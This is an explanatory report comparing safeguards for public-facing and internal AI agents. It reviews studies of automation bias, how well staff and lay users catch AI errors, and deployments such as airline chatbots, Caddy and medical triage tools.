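# Why AI agents that face the public need different safeguards from agents used inside an organisation

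## What makes an agent public-facing

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that, with some independence, answers questions or takes actions for someone, such as issuing a refund. Organisations use some agents to help their own staff and others to deal directly with customers, patients or citizens. Companies and regulators often set different safeguards for the two uses, even when the software is identical. The usual reason is that the two uses differ in what happens between the agent's output and its effect on somebody.

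An airline might use the same AI assistant for refund requests in its call centre and on its website. In the call centre, a clerk enters the caller's question, the assistant looks up the booking and the fare rules, and the clerk reads its draft answer before replying to the caller. On the website, the assistant sends its answer straight to the customer. If the assistant wrongly promises a cash refund on a ticket that qualifies only for a voucher, a clerk who has handled dozens of these claims may well spot the mistake and delete it. A customer on the website has probably never read the fare rules and has no particular reason to doubt the promise, so they buy a replacement ticket expecting a cash refund that they will not receive.

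The airline is the deployer, meaning the organisation that puts an agent to use, whether or not it built the agent. Deployers often have no role in training the underlying model. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of the AI risks that large companies acknowledge in public, gives the example of one image-recognition model in two settings. A hospital that uses it to diagnose skin cancer could harm patients if it is less accurate on darker skin, while a retailer that uses it to process returned stock could lose money to fraudsters. The harm depends on how the model is used, which each organisation controls even though neither controlled the training.

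In the call centre, the airline's assistant is an internal agent because its output goes first to the deployer's own staff. On the website it is a public-facing agent because its output reaches customers (or, in other settings, patients or citizens) without a staff member reading it first. The *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), make a similar distinction. They define "external-facing" chatbots as those used by outside parties such as customers or the public, give Singapore Airlines' Kris chatbot as an example, and exclude tools used only by staff. IMDA's distinction depends on who uses the chatbot, while the definition above depends on who reads the output first, but most chatbots would be classified the same way under both.

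*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, reserves the word "agent" for systems that plan a step, act, observe the result and repeat. That would exclude the refund assistant. The wider definition suits a question about audiences better, because a customer can lose money on a wrong answer whether or not the system that gave it works in such a loop.

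### The reader's check

The reader's check is whatever the person who receives an output does to find out whether it is right before acting on it, such as what the clerk does between reading the draft and speaking to the caller. Asking who reads the output before it takes effect is enough to label a deployment internal or public-facing, but not to establish that a check exists. A check also requires that the reader have the knowledge, time, motive and authority to reject what the agent produced. A clerk in the first week of the job may not know the fare rules, and an experienced one may know them but have only twenty seconds. A clerk whose bonus depends on calls per hour has a reason to pass on whatever is on the screen, and one who needs a manager's permission to depart from the draft will often not ask for it.

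The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), uses a similar test for significant decisions that software makes about people. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* explains that UK law sets special rules for these decisions when no human was meaningfully involved. *Automated decision making: ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, summarises the ICO's draft conditions for meaningful involvement. The reviewer must look at the decision while it can still be changed, be able to change it, have enough training to understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. These conditions cover the reviewer's knowledge and authority. Burges Salmon's list does not include time or motive, which are probably the first to run short in a call centre, although the ICO does rule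 out a "token gesture".

### Where the label and the check come apart

Suppose the clerk reads the assistant's answer aloud to a caller as it appears. The agent still counts as internal because a member of staff sees the words first. But this is little of a check, since the caller has already heard a wrong sentence by the time the clerk notices the error.

An organisation can keep the check in a setting like this, though responses take longer. The UK government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence developed Caddy, an assistant for contact-centre advisers, with a local branch of Citizens Advice, a network of charities that gives free advice to the public. *Introducing Caddy*, written by the developers, explains that the system's response goes to an experienced supervisor, and the adviser who asked the question sees it only if the supervisor approves. If not, the adviser sees the supervisor's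 comments instead. The client never deals with the software. According to Stanford Law School's account of the project, one of the project's rules is that clients must always speak to a human. The project summary, *Caddy*, gives a turnaround of about four minutes and reports that, in a randomised trial, 80% of responses were good enough to pass to advisers without revision.

So about one response in five was not. Reviewers had more to correct at Money Advice Trust (2026), a debt-advice charity that ran two pilots, each with 20 advisers, of an AI system that drafts letters to clients. Just over 45% of the letters met the standard for sending without edits, and a further 47% met it after an adviser edited them for two or three minutes at most. If the charity had sent every draft unread, roughly half its clients would have received a letter below its standard. These figures count only the faults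 that reviewers found. Reviewers may have missed others, because people who work with automated advice are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a recommendation despite evidence against it.

A benefits bot for employees is internal, but its users are in the same position as customers. An employee who asks how much parental leave is left does not know the answer, has no say over the policy, and bears the loss if the bot is wrong. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) divides users along these lines. The first group is people who interact with an agent that acts on the organisation's behalf, including users of an internal human-resources agent as well as customers of a sales or service agent. The second is staff who build an agent into their own work, as programmers do with coding assistants.

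The same framework gives the example of Dayos, a business-automation company whose agent handles internal IT requests. About 60% of tickets, such as password resets and access requests, involve no engineer. The agent proposes a fix, the employee who raised the ticket confirms or objects, and the ticket closes. An engineer must approve the fix for another 30%, and the agent does not touch the remaining 10%. An employee can tell whether a new password works but cannot audit an access permission, and Dayos does not rely on them to do so. As a substitute for an expert's check on each ticket, it limits full automation to actions it can reverse, and a reviewer examines a sample of them biweekly.

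Professional clients may know more about a subject than the company whose agent answers them. If a software supplier's agent answers questions from a multinational's tax department, nobody at the supplier reads the answers first, but the people who receive them may know more about tax than anyone the supplier employs. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made an allowance for this in its 2025 *Usage policy update*, which limited its requirements for high-risk uses, including human review and disclosure, to consumer-facing outputs and exempted dealings between businesses. Being a business is only a rough proxy for expertise, because a café owner who asks a bank's agent about a business loan also counts as a business but has no finance department.

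Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* bases its review requirement on who could be affected. In fields such as law, medicine, credit and public benefits, a qualified person with authority to change the output must review it before it reaches an individual who might rely on it, or before anyone uses it to implement a decision. Internal drafting and research are exempt as long as they are not the final recommendation.

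The second half of that rule matters for agents whose output the public never sees. For example, an agent that scores benefit claimants for fraud risk, for a caseworker to read, is internal by any definition. If the caseworker investigates the file and sometimes overrules the score, that check protects the claimant. But if the caseworker nearly always follows the score, the agent in effect decides the case. Unlike a customer who reads a chatbot's answer, the claimant never sees the score and so cannot contest it.

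The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a score of this sort in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The German credit agency SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will meet payment commitments, and a bank then decides whether to lend. The court held that SCHUFA's calculation is itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it, even though it looks like mere advice to a human. As Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, the court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave, which said that a poor score almost always leads to a refusal. Some recruitment seems to work similarly. The law blog Inside Privacy, in *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, reports that many employers described their recruitment software to the ICO as decision support, but the regulator's evidence suggested that there was often no meaningful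 human involvement.

### Who uses agents now

The best available count of who uses working agents comes from a fairly small survey in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026). Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people who build agents. Of 306 survey responses, 86 concerned systems in production or on trial with users, and 67 of those included an answer to the question about users. Internal employees were the main users of 35 of these systems (52.2%) and external customers of 27 (40.3%). The other 5 (7.5%) mainly served other software.

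The first two groups therefore differ by eight answers, and the sample was not random. The researchers recruited through an agent conference, a meetup, an online course at Berkeley and their own professional networks, and they warn against treating the results as fixed estimates of prevalence. "External customers" is also a broader category than the public. Pan and colleagues found that even outward-facing systems typically support specialists who check the output, so the share of agents whose output reaches a layperson unchecked is presumably well below 40%, at least for 2025.

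According to the interviews, teams often chose to deploy agents internally first because they had not yet solved reliability and security problems. Inside the organisation, mistakes had less serious consequences, and an engineer was available to intervene or overrule the agent. When teams built agents for outsiders, they restricted them more tightly, with retrieval from specified document stores, fixed sequences of actions and required human approval at critical steps. The longest written instructions, some above 10,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), were typically for agents serving external clients.

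Reid and colleagues found much the same division in mid-2026, when they consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups. Agents for staff did open-ended work whose output a person could review or, if it was code, a program could test. Agents for outsiders did narrow, high-volume jobs, such as answering customer queries from a handbook, and refused when they found no relevant source. Reid and colleagues thought it unclear whether flexible, highly autonomous agents had any viable outward-facing use yet. Both studies record what practitioners do and why. The practitioners believe that employees catch the errors, but neither study measured whether they do.

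### The argument for different safeguards

The reasoning behind this practice has four premises.

1. Some of an agent's outputs are wrong.
2. Employees catch more of the wrong ones than members of the public do.
3. The deployer answers for what reaches the public.
4. Anyone can address a public-facing agent, including people who want to manipulate it and people in distress.

When an agent faces the public, the deployer must find another way to provide the check that an employee would have provided.

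The first premise is the least controversial. Better models make fewer mistakes, but the argument requires only that agents make some, and the teams that Pan and colleagues studied still named reliability as their main difficulty. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which compares detection rates, meaning the share of wrong outputs that readers recognise as wrong before the outputs take effect. Employees could be poor at catching errors and the premise would still hold if the public were worse. It would fail if the public caught as many errors as employees do, and putting an agent on a website would then not reduce checking. It would also fail if employees caught as few errors as the public, but then the call centre would be no safer than the website, and the internal agent would also need a substitute for the check.

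The third premise needs some care, because an airline is also responsible for what its clerks tell callers. The difference is that when customers use the agent directly, no clerk can catch a wrong answer before they rely on it. A tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot gave a customer a wrong account of a fare rule. The fourth premise is separate from the others and would hold even if the agent answered every honest question correctly, because a clerk also notices when a caller is trying to get into someone else's booking or is in tears.

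A public-facing agent does not necessarily need stricter safeguards than an internal one. IMDA asks organisations to do more for the staff who work with agents than for people who only interact with them. Organisations should tell both groups that they are dealing with an agent, what it may do, how it handles their data and whom to contact when it goes wrong. Staff should also get training in how agents fail and how to oversee them, and enough practice to keep skills they might lose by relying on the agent. Internal agents also tend to have wider powers. An airline's website assistant that can open only the logged-in customer's booking, and declines anything beyond the fare rules, may well need less supervision than a call-centre version that can open every passenger's record and issue payments. The airline would focus on keeping the website assistant's answers narrow and giving customers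 a quick route to a person. In the call centre, it would focus on training its clerks and limiting what the assistant can access.

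## How well employees check what an AI tells them

Professionals who use AI at work tend to say that they read its answers carefully. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026), an interview study of trainee general practitioners in Germany, most participants said that the doctor remains responsible for the decision. One said of an AI's answer, "I would never simply adopt it or rely on it." *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) summarises a survey in which knowledge workers reported checking AI output against the sources it cited or against independent ones. They also said that a lack of time limited how critically they could think.

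Employees cannot report errors they failed to notice, so researchers give them advice known to be wrong and count how often they follow it. Most of these experiments involve doctors, which limits how far the results apply to an airline's call centre. Some evidence also exists for customer-service staff and lawyers, but it is less direct.

### Automation bias and its opposite

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) divides the mistakes caused by automation bias into errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and errors of omission, in which the clinician fails to act because the AI didn't prompt them to. A clerk in the airline's call centre makes an error of commission by reading out the promise of a cash refund while the fare rules that contradict it are open on the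 next screen. Suppose instead that the airline owes the caller compensation for a cancelled flight, but the assistant's draft doesn't mention it. A clerk who would normally have thought of the compensation, but doesn't because the draft looks complete, makes an error of omission.

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. A pilot might shut down a healthy engine because of a false alarm, or miss a fault because no alarm sounded. Medical researchers later documented the same bias in people using software that supports clinical decisions, as Sánchez (2026) recounts in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning. Unlike a cockpit alarm, which is a light or a sound, a language model such as ChatGPT produces fluent, assured prose. Sánchez thinks this could make automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested it directly.

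Over-reliance means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong, whatever the cause. The cause may be bias, but it may also be complacency, meaning that someone has stopped monitoring a system closely because it has worked well for months. Workers often put in less effort as AI tools improve, according to an experiment with recruiters that Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite in *Generative AI in Action*. Over-reliance can also result from justified trust. A clerk who accepts drafts from an assistant that is right 98 times in 100 is behaving sensibly, but will still pass on two wrong answers in every 100.

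People can also trust AI too little. Medical Economics reports that roughly three-quarters of studies on "algorithm aversion" find that people distrust and override algorithmic advice even after hearing that it is more accurate than they are, and that highly trained experts do so most. Aversion may partly explain the results of a trial that Sánchez describes, in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Some physicians used only their usual resources, while others also had OpenAI's GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model working alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, or they may have prompted the model badly, but the trial did not test either explanation.

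Aversion to AI advice makes it harder to measure how well people check it. A clerk who rejects half of all drafts at random will reject about half of the wrong ones, which looks like a 50% detection rate even though the clerk cannot tell good drafts from bad. A fair test therefore also has to measure how often people reject correct advice.

### Doctors given wrong advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

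Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were right, so a hospital that assessed its radiologists only on those images would have had little idea which of them could work well without the system.

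The experiment did not include readings without a suggestion, so the fall from 79.7% to 19.8% combines the harm done by a wrong suggestion with the loss of help from a right one. An unaided beginner would probably have scored somewhere in between. Beginners may also have rejected wrong suggestions more than 19.8% of the time, because a radiologist can reject a wrong grade and then choose another wrong one. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same incorrect advice impaired physicians' accuracy about as much when they believed it came from a human expert as when they believed it came from an AI.

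Errors of omission are harder to study, but in one small experiment, ten breast-screening readers from England's National Health Service examined 60 cases both with and without AI prompts, Sánchez reports. On the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes and found that they looked at these cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. An employee who reads a draft faces a similar difficulty, because looking up a rule that the draft cites is easier than noticing one that it leaves out.

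An employer might hope to solve the problem with training. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% chose to do so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

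The physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed version scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. That is an average across six cases, and in three of them both groups had the same advice. If all the harm occurred in the other three, the loss there was about 28 points. As Sánchez points out, every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot show how much the training helped. The 20 hours of training did not prevent the effect in this group.

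Doctors sometimes make the same mistake as an AI assistant independently, which can look like deference. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a study that separated the two. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses as the conversation went on. In the others, it ran out of the doctor's sight. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations where they could see the assistant, compared with 38.8% where they could not.

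More than two-thirds of the apparent deference would therefore have happened anyway. The display added about 17 points, and the study was too small to rule out chance as the cause. The assistant also helped. The doctors' lists of up to three diagnoses included a correct one in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without. That comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because the unassisted doctors were not allowed to look anything up. One of the researchers is also affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

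### Customer-service staff and lawyers

The closest substitute for evidence from the airline's call centre is a field experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, which Ni and colleagues analysed. For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave an AI assistant to 2,895 of 5,940 customer-service staff, all with less than a year in the job. At the start of each chat about an order, the assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Staff could send the suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it.

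Ni and colleagues compared the problem the assistant identified with the one the staff member recorded at the end of the chat. Staff whose customer ratings before the experiment were in the bottom fifth used 40.4% of suggestions when the two matched and 37.0% when they did not. Staff in the top fifth used suggestions about half as often (19.7% and 15.5%), but they turned down good suggestions nearly as often as bad ones, and Ni and colleagues found no evidence that they were better at detecting errors. Staff in the bottom fifth took 7.7 seconds on average to accept or reject a suggestion, and those in the top fifth took 6.4.

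A mismatch is only a rough sign that the assistant was wrong. The customer may have raised a different problem later in the chat, and staff who accepted a suggestion may have recorded its category because they had accepted it. Still, if these staff had been reading critically, the gap should have been much wider than three or four points. Customer ratings and repeat contacts would not have alerted Alibaba's managers either. Customers rated staff who had the assistant slightly higher, but came back with the same problem within three days just as often.

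Lawyers have more time than this and a strong professional reason to check. Yet *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) identified more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number is growing each year. Some filers had no lawyer, but many were lawyers, and several of those told the court that they had lacked the time to check. A fabricated citation is about the easiest AI error to catch, since looking up the reference is enough, but these lawyers presumably had not done so.

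The count leaves out every lawyer who found a false citation and removed it before filing. Use of AI for legal drafting has also grown, so the total could rise even if the average lawyer had become more careful. The count does show that professional training and a duty to the court do not guarantee that a lawyer will make even a basic check.

Subtler errors take more work to find. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a study of public defenders' views on AI, one lawyer described asking a legal research tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The lawyer explained that the tool can give a plausible answer and cite a real case that does not support it. Someone has to read the case to discover the error.

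### What helps a reader catch an error

Employees with more expertise are better, sometimes much better, at catching an AI's mistakes. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 radiology residents were given 15 written breast-imaging cases, each with an AI's estimate of the risk of cancer. Residents early in their training chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. Advanced residents' accuracy barely changed, at 90.7% and 89.3%.

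That is far better than the very experienced radiologists did in the study by Dratsch and colleagues. The most likely reason is that the errors were easier to see. The wrong estimates differed from the right ones by at least 33 percentage points, and the resident had a written report of the findings, whereas Dratsch's radiologists had to interpret the image themselves.

How hard an AI's output is to check seems to matter about as much as expertise. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, summarises research that found people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to check independently. Sánchez offers this as a possible reason why AI has improved cancer detection in large trials but did not improve open-ended diagnosis in the trial by Goh and colleagues. A radiologist can check a marked spot on an image by looking at it, whereas checking a proposed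 diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one.

Source citations make an AI's answers easier to check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), links citations to less reliance on incorrect answers, whereas explanations without sources can increase reliance on correct and incorrect answers alike. A general warning does little. Medical students who saw the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes took its diagnostic advice as readily as students who did not see it. Telling people where a particular system tends to fail has worked better, though Blanchard and colleagues found few studies of this approach.

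*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) provides more favourable evidence on explanations. The researchers asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases. One group had no AI, and the others saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five possibilities or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the argument were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and the researchers conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors.

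Their figures on wrong diagnoses only partly support that conclusion. When the first diagnosis on the ranked list was wrong, radiologists who saw the list gave it as their own answer in 63% to 80% of cases. Those who saw the step-by-step argument followed a wrong diagnosis in about 30% of cases, but so did those who saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation (25% to 31%). These percentages rest on only four to seven wrong diagnoses per format. The safest reading is that a list of plausible alternatives made a wrong answer more persuasive, and that the argument did not help radiologists reject more wrong answers than a bare diagnosis did.

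Another proposal is that employees decide before they see the AI's advice, so that they have their own answer to compare with it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested both orders with 70 US physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, those who answered first and then revised scored 82%, and those with only conventional resources scored 75%. The trial was too small to detect a three-point difference between the two orders. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first.

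The trial's design may have weakened the argument for having physicians answer first. Those who did gave their answers to the AI, which was then supposed to analyse the case independently. In a sample of 29 such cases, the AI's own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. In many cases, then, the AI's second opinion partly repeated the physician's. An organisation that wants independent answers would have to keep the employee's answer from the AI and the AI's answer from the employee until both have answered. Everett and colleagues also planted no errors, so their trial measured accuracy and provides little evidence of how well physicians detect errors.

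A more direct approach is to point readers to the outputs that most need checking. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained planted errors in three cases. Half the physicians also saw the model's benchmark score and, for each case, a traffic-light accuracy rating from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. Because the other models did part of the checking, the method presumably depends on them not making the same mistakes as the first.

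There is less experimental evidence on time pressure and accountability. Knowledge workers and lawyers both blame a lack of time for not checking, but at Alibaba, staff handling more chats at once used the assistant less often. Hurried people may fall back on habit, which protects them from bad advice only if their habit is to ignore the AI. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America that automation bias can decrease when users feel accountable for their own decisions. Courts do hold lawyers accountable, and Liu and colleagues report that judges have increased sanctions because lighter ones failed to deter. Sanctions give lawyers a reason to check, but they don't relieve the time pressure that lawyers blame.

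### From the experiments to the workplace

A deployer can't simply adopt the detection rate from any of the medical experiments with wrong advice. The samples were small, with 27, 44, 20 and 13 participants in the main experiments. The AI in the mammography study was simulated, and no patient's health depended on the answers. Doctors may well take more care with real patients. On the other hand, between 30% and 50% of the advice was wrong in the studies by Dratsch and by Qazi, far more than in systems that hospitals use. People who meet an error every few minutes have much more reason to stay alert than people who have seen 200 correct drafts in a row.

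*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real consultations, reports more reassuring results. The researchers looked for systematic differences between doctors' notes from consultations with and without the chatbot's help, and could hardly tell them apart. The doctors were evidently not copying the chatbot wholesale. However, the researchers did not separately examine cases where the chatbot was wrong, so the trial does not show whether the doctors would have caught its errors.

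Employees may also become less able to check an AI's work as they use it. In the three months before four Polish endoscopy centres introduced an AI detection tool, 19 experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies, Sánchez reports. In the three months afterwards, the rate in colonoscopies done without AI was 22.4%. A change in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop, since nobody randomised the doctors or the timing.

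Some AI failures are impossible for any one employee to spot. Hundreds of US hospitals used a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone outside the company that developed it had evaluated it. When researchers tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Clinicians saw its alerts one patient at a time, so they had no way to notice how often it missed sepsis.

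The evidence therefore supports only a weak version of the premise that employees catch errors. They catch some, and experts catch more, especially when they have the material for checking in front of them. When the advice was wrong, the share of right answers ranged from about 20% among inexperienced radiologists to about 90% among advanced residents, and a deployer cannot tell from job titles or course certificates where its own staff fall in that range. A new clerk who spends seven seconds on each draft is more like Alibaba's recruits than like a senior radiologist. That clerk may still do better than a customer on the website, and the argument for different safeguards requires only that.

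## What members of the public do with an AI's answer

A customer who asks an airline's website assistant about a refund can get a bad result in two ways. The assistant may promise cash on a voucher-only ticket, and the customer may believe it. Or the assistant may be able to give the right answer, but the customer doesn't mention that the airline cancelled the flight, or reads a reply that sets out three possibilities and acts on the wrong one. Saying that the public can't check an AI's answers describes only the first problem. In a call centre, a good clerk protects the caller from both by rejecting the AI's bad drafts and asking what happened to the flight.

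The two problems also need different remedies. A more accurate model makes fewer false promises, but it must also ask about the cancellation to help the customer who leaves it out.

### The Oxford trial

The best evidence on people failing to benefit from an AI's right answers comes from medicine. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) tested whether AI models help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions relevant to each scenario. The researchers then asked 1,298 UK adults to work through one or two scenarios as if the symptoms were their own. Three groups each had to consult a different AI model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used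 whatever they normally would at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

Given the full text of the scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group had 1.76 times the AI users' odds of naming a relevant condition and chose the right action about as often.

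The drop from 94.9% to 34.5% may exaggerate the loss somewhat. An answer counted as correct if it included a single match, and people named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed more had more chances to be right. The comparison with the control group is less affected, because people gave the final answers in both groups.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the trial's transcripts closely and found that in 16 of them the person's first message left out some of the information the model needed. Only seven of those 16 people mentioned further symptoms later. Across the trial, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, well below the rate when they were given the full text.

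The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34.0% of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions that people put in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than picking from the suggestions at random. Roughly half the people who were shown a relevant condition failed to name one in their answer.

The models were also inconsistent in ways that no single user could notice. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One got the correct advice, to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. Some users managed the models well. A few steered the conversation away from a mistake, and one held back a detail to test the model's suggestions against it.

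The main argument for testing with real users is that the usual tests before launch would not have predicted any of this. Bean and colleagues scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while the people using it scored below 20%. They also replaced the participants with another AI model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but they did poorly on different scenarios from the ones people found hard.

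The participants were not ill and earned £2.25 each, so they may have tried less hard than a worried patient would, though they were presumably also calmer. The bigger limitation is that the data date from August to October 2024, and all three models are long out of date.

### What newer models change

Current models give better medical answers. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, put 22 questions about vascular disease and surgery to five public chatbots in May 2026. Of the 110 answers, 107 earned the top mark for agreement with clinical guidelines, and none met the researchers' criteria for high risk. However, even the most readable chatbot's answers averaged above an eleventh-grade reading level, while the recommended level for patient information is sixth grade. Some patients will receive a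 correct answer they can't follow.

AI can also do better than the official alternative. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared ChatGPT and Gemini with the online symptom checker of NHS 111, the UK's non-emergency health line. Both AI systems sent all five emergency cases to hospital, but the symptom checker recommended a call with a nurse for one of them, a sudden form of glaucoma.

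The most widely reported result of 2026 was much less favourable. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested the consumer health product that OpenAI launched in January. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. Those 64 responses were to only four written cases, each describing either a severe asthma attack or a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The product made no such error in a further 128 responses to textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis.

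The test format may also have affected the results, since the researchers required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters and did not let it ask questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave six other recent models the basic versions of the same four cases. With the original instructions, 17% of responses were not urgent enough. When the models answered in ordinary prose, the figure rose to 50%, but all the answers in that 50% told the patient to get care the same day, which the scoring counted as less than an emergency.

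In 60% of the prose answers, the advice to go to hospital depended on something the patient had to check or report. This may be sensible, and a doctor on the telephone might give similar advice, but it works only if patients make the check and understand the result, and the Oxford trial gives little reason to expect that they will.

In these tests, researchers wrote or selected the questions, but in Google's *SymptomAI* study (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), 13,917 people described their own symptoms to an AI agent in the Fitbit app. Some talked to a chatbot that let them lead the conversation. Others talked to agents that interviewed them before offering possible diagnoses, and those agents were about 28% more accurate on average. Across 517 cases, clinicians who read the same transcripts included the right diagnosis in a list of five less often than the AI did, although they couldn't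 ask questions of their own.

An agent that asks questions can therefore recover much of what people leave out. The study doesn't show whether people then use the answer, because Breda and colleagues scored the agent's list rather than the user's decision. They also counted a diagnosis as right if it matched what participants said a health professional had told them.

AI models' advice on household finances also depends on what people ask, according to *AI Financial Advice* (2026). The paper found that the advice broadly agrees with economists' theory of how to save and spend over a lifetime, but that it varies with people's gender, financial literacy and previous experience of AI.

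### Telling good advice from bad

Early experiments suggested that lay people could hardly distinguish good medical advice from bad. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, showed 300 people answers to real patients' questions. Some answers came from doctors on an online forum and others from an AI model, and physicians had sorted the AI answers into high and low accuracy. Participants found the low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and were about as inclined to follow them. However, the low-accuracy group included answers that most of the physicians had marked as "maybe" accurate, so participants were not necessarily accepting plain errors.

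A more recent survey found that people rejected inaccurate chatbot advice about symptoms more often than they accepted it. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, 15 chatbot answers about common symptoms, five of them inaccurate. On average, 58% of participants rejected the inaccurate answers, 23% accepted them and the rest were neutral. Across the five answers, rejection ranged from 42% to 77% and acceptance from 11% to 36%. Participants rejected only 14% of the accurate advice, so general suspicion of the chatbot does not explain why they rejected the bad advice.

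On these figures, members of the public were much better at telling good answers from bad than the customer-service staff at Alibaba, who used good and bad suggestions almost equally often. But the comparison overstates how well the public would do in practice, because survey respondents were asked directly whether each answer was accurate, which few customers ask themselves, and had no other chats waiting.

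Some of the errors were also crude. The inaccurate answer that most people rejected told a heartburn sufferer to ignore the problem because "Heartburn is never dangerous." The one that most people accepted was more plausible, and attributed a headache with disturbed vision to eye strain or dehydration. Denecke and Gabarron themselves decided which answers were inaccurate, without a clinician's review, and asked people what they would do rather than what they had done.

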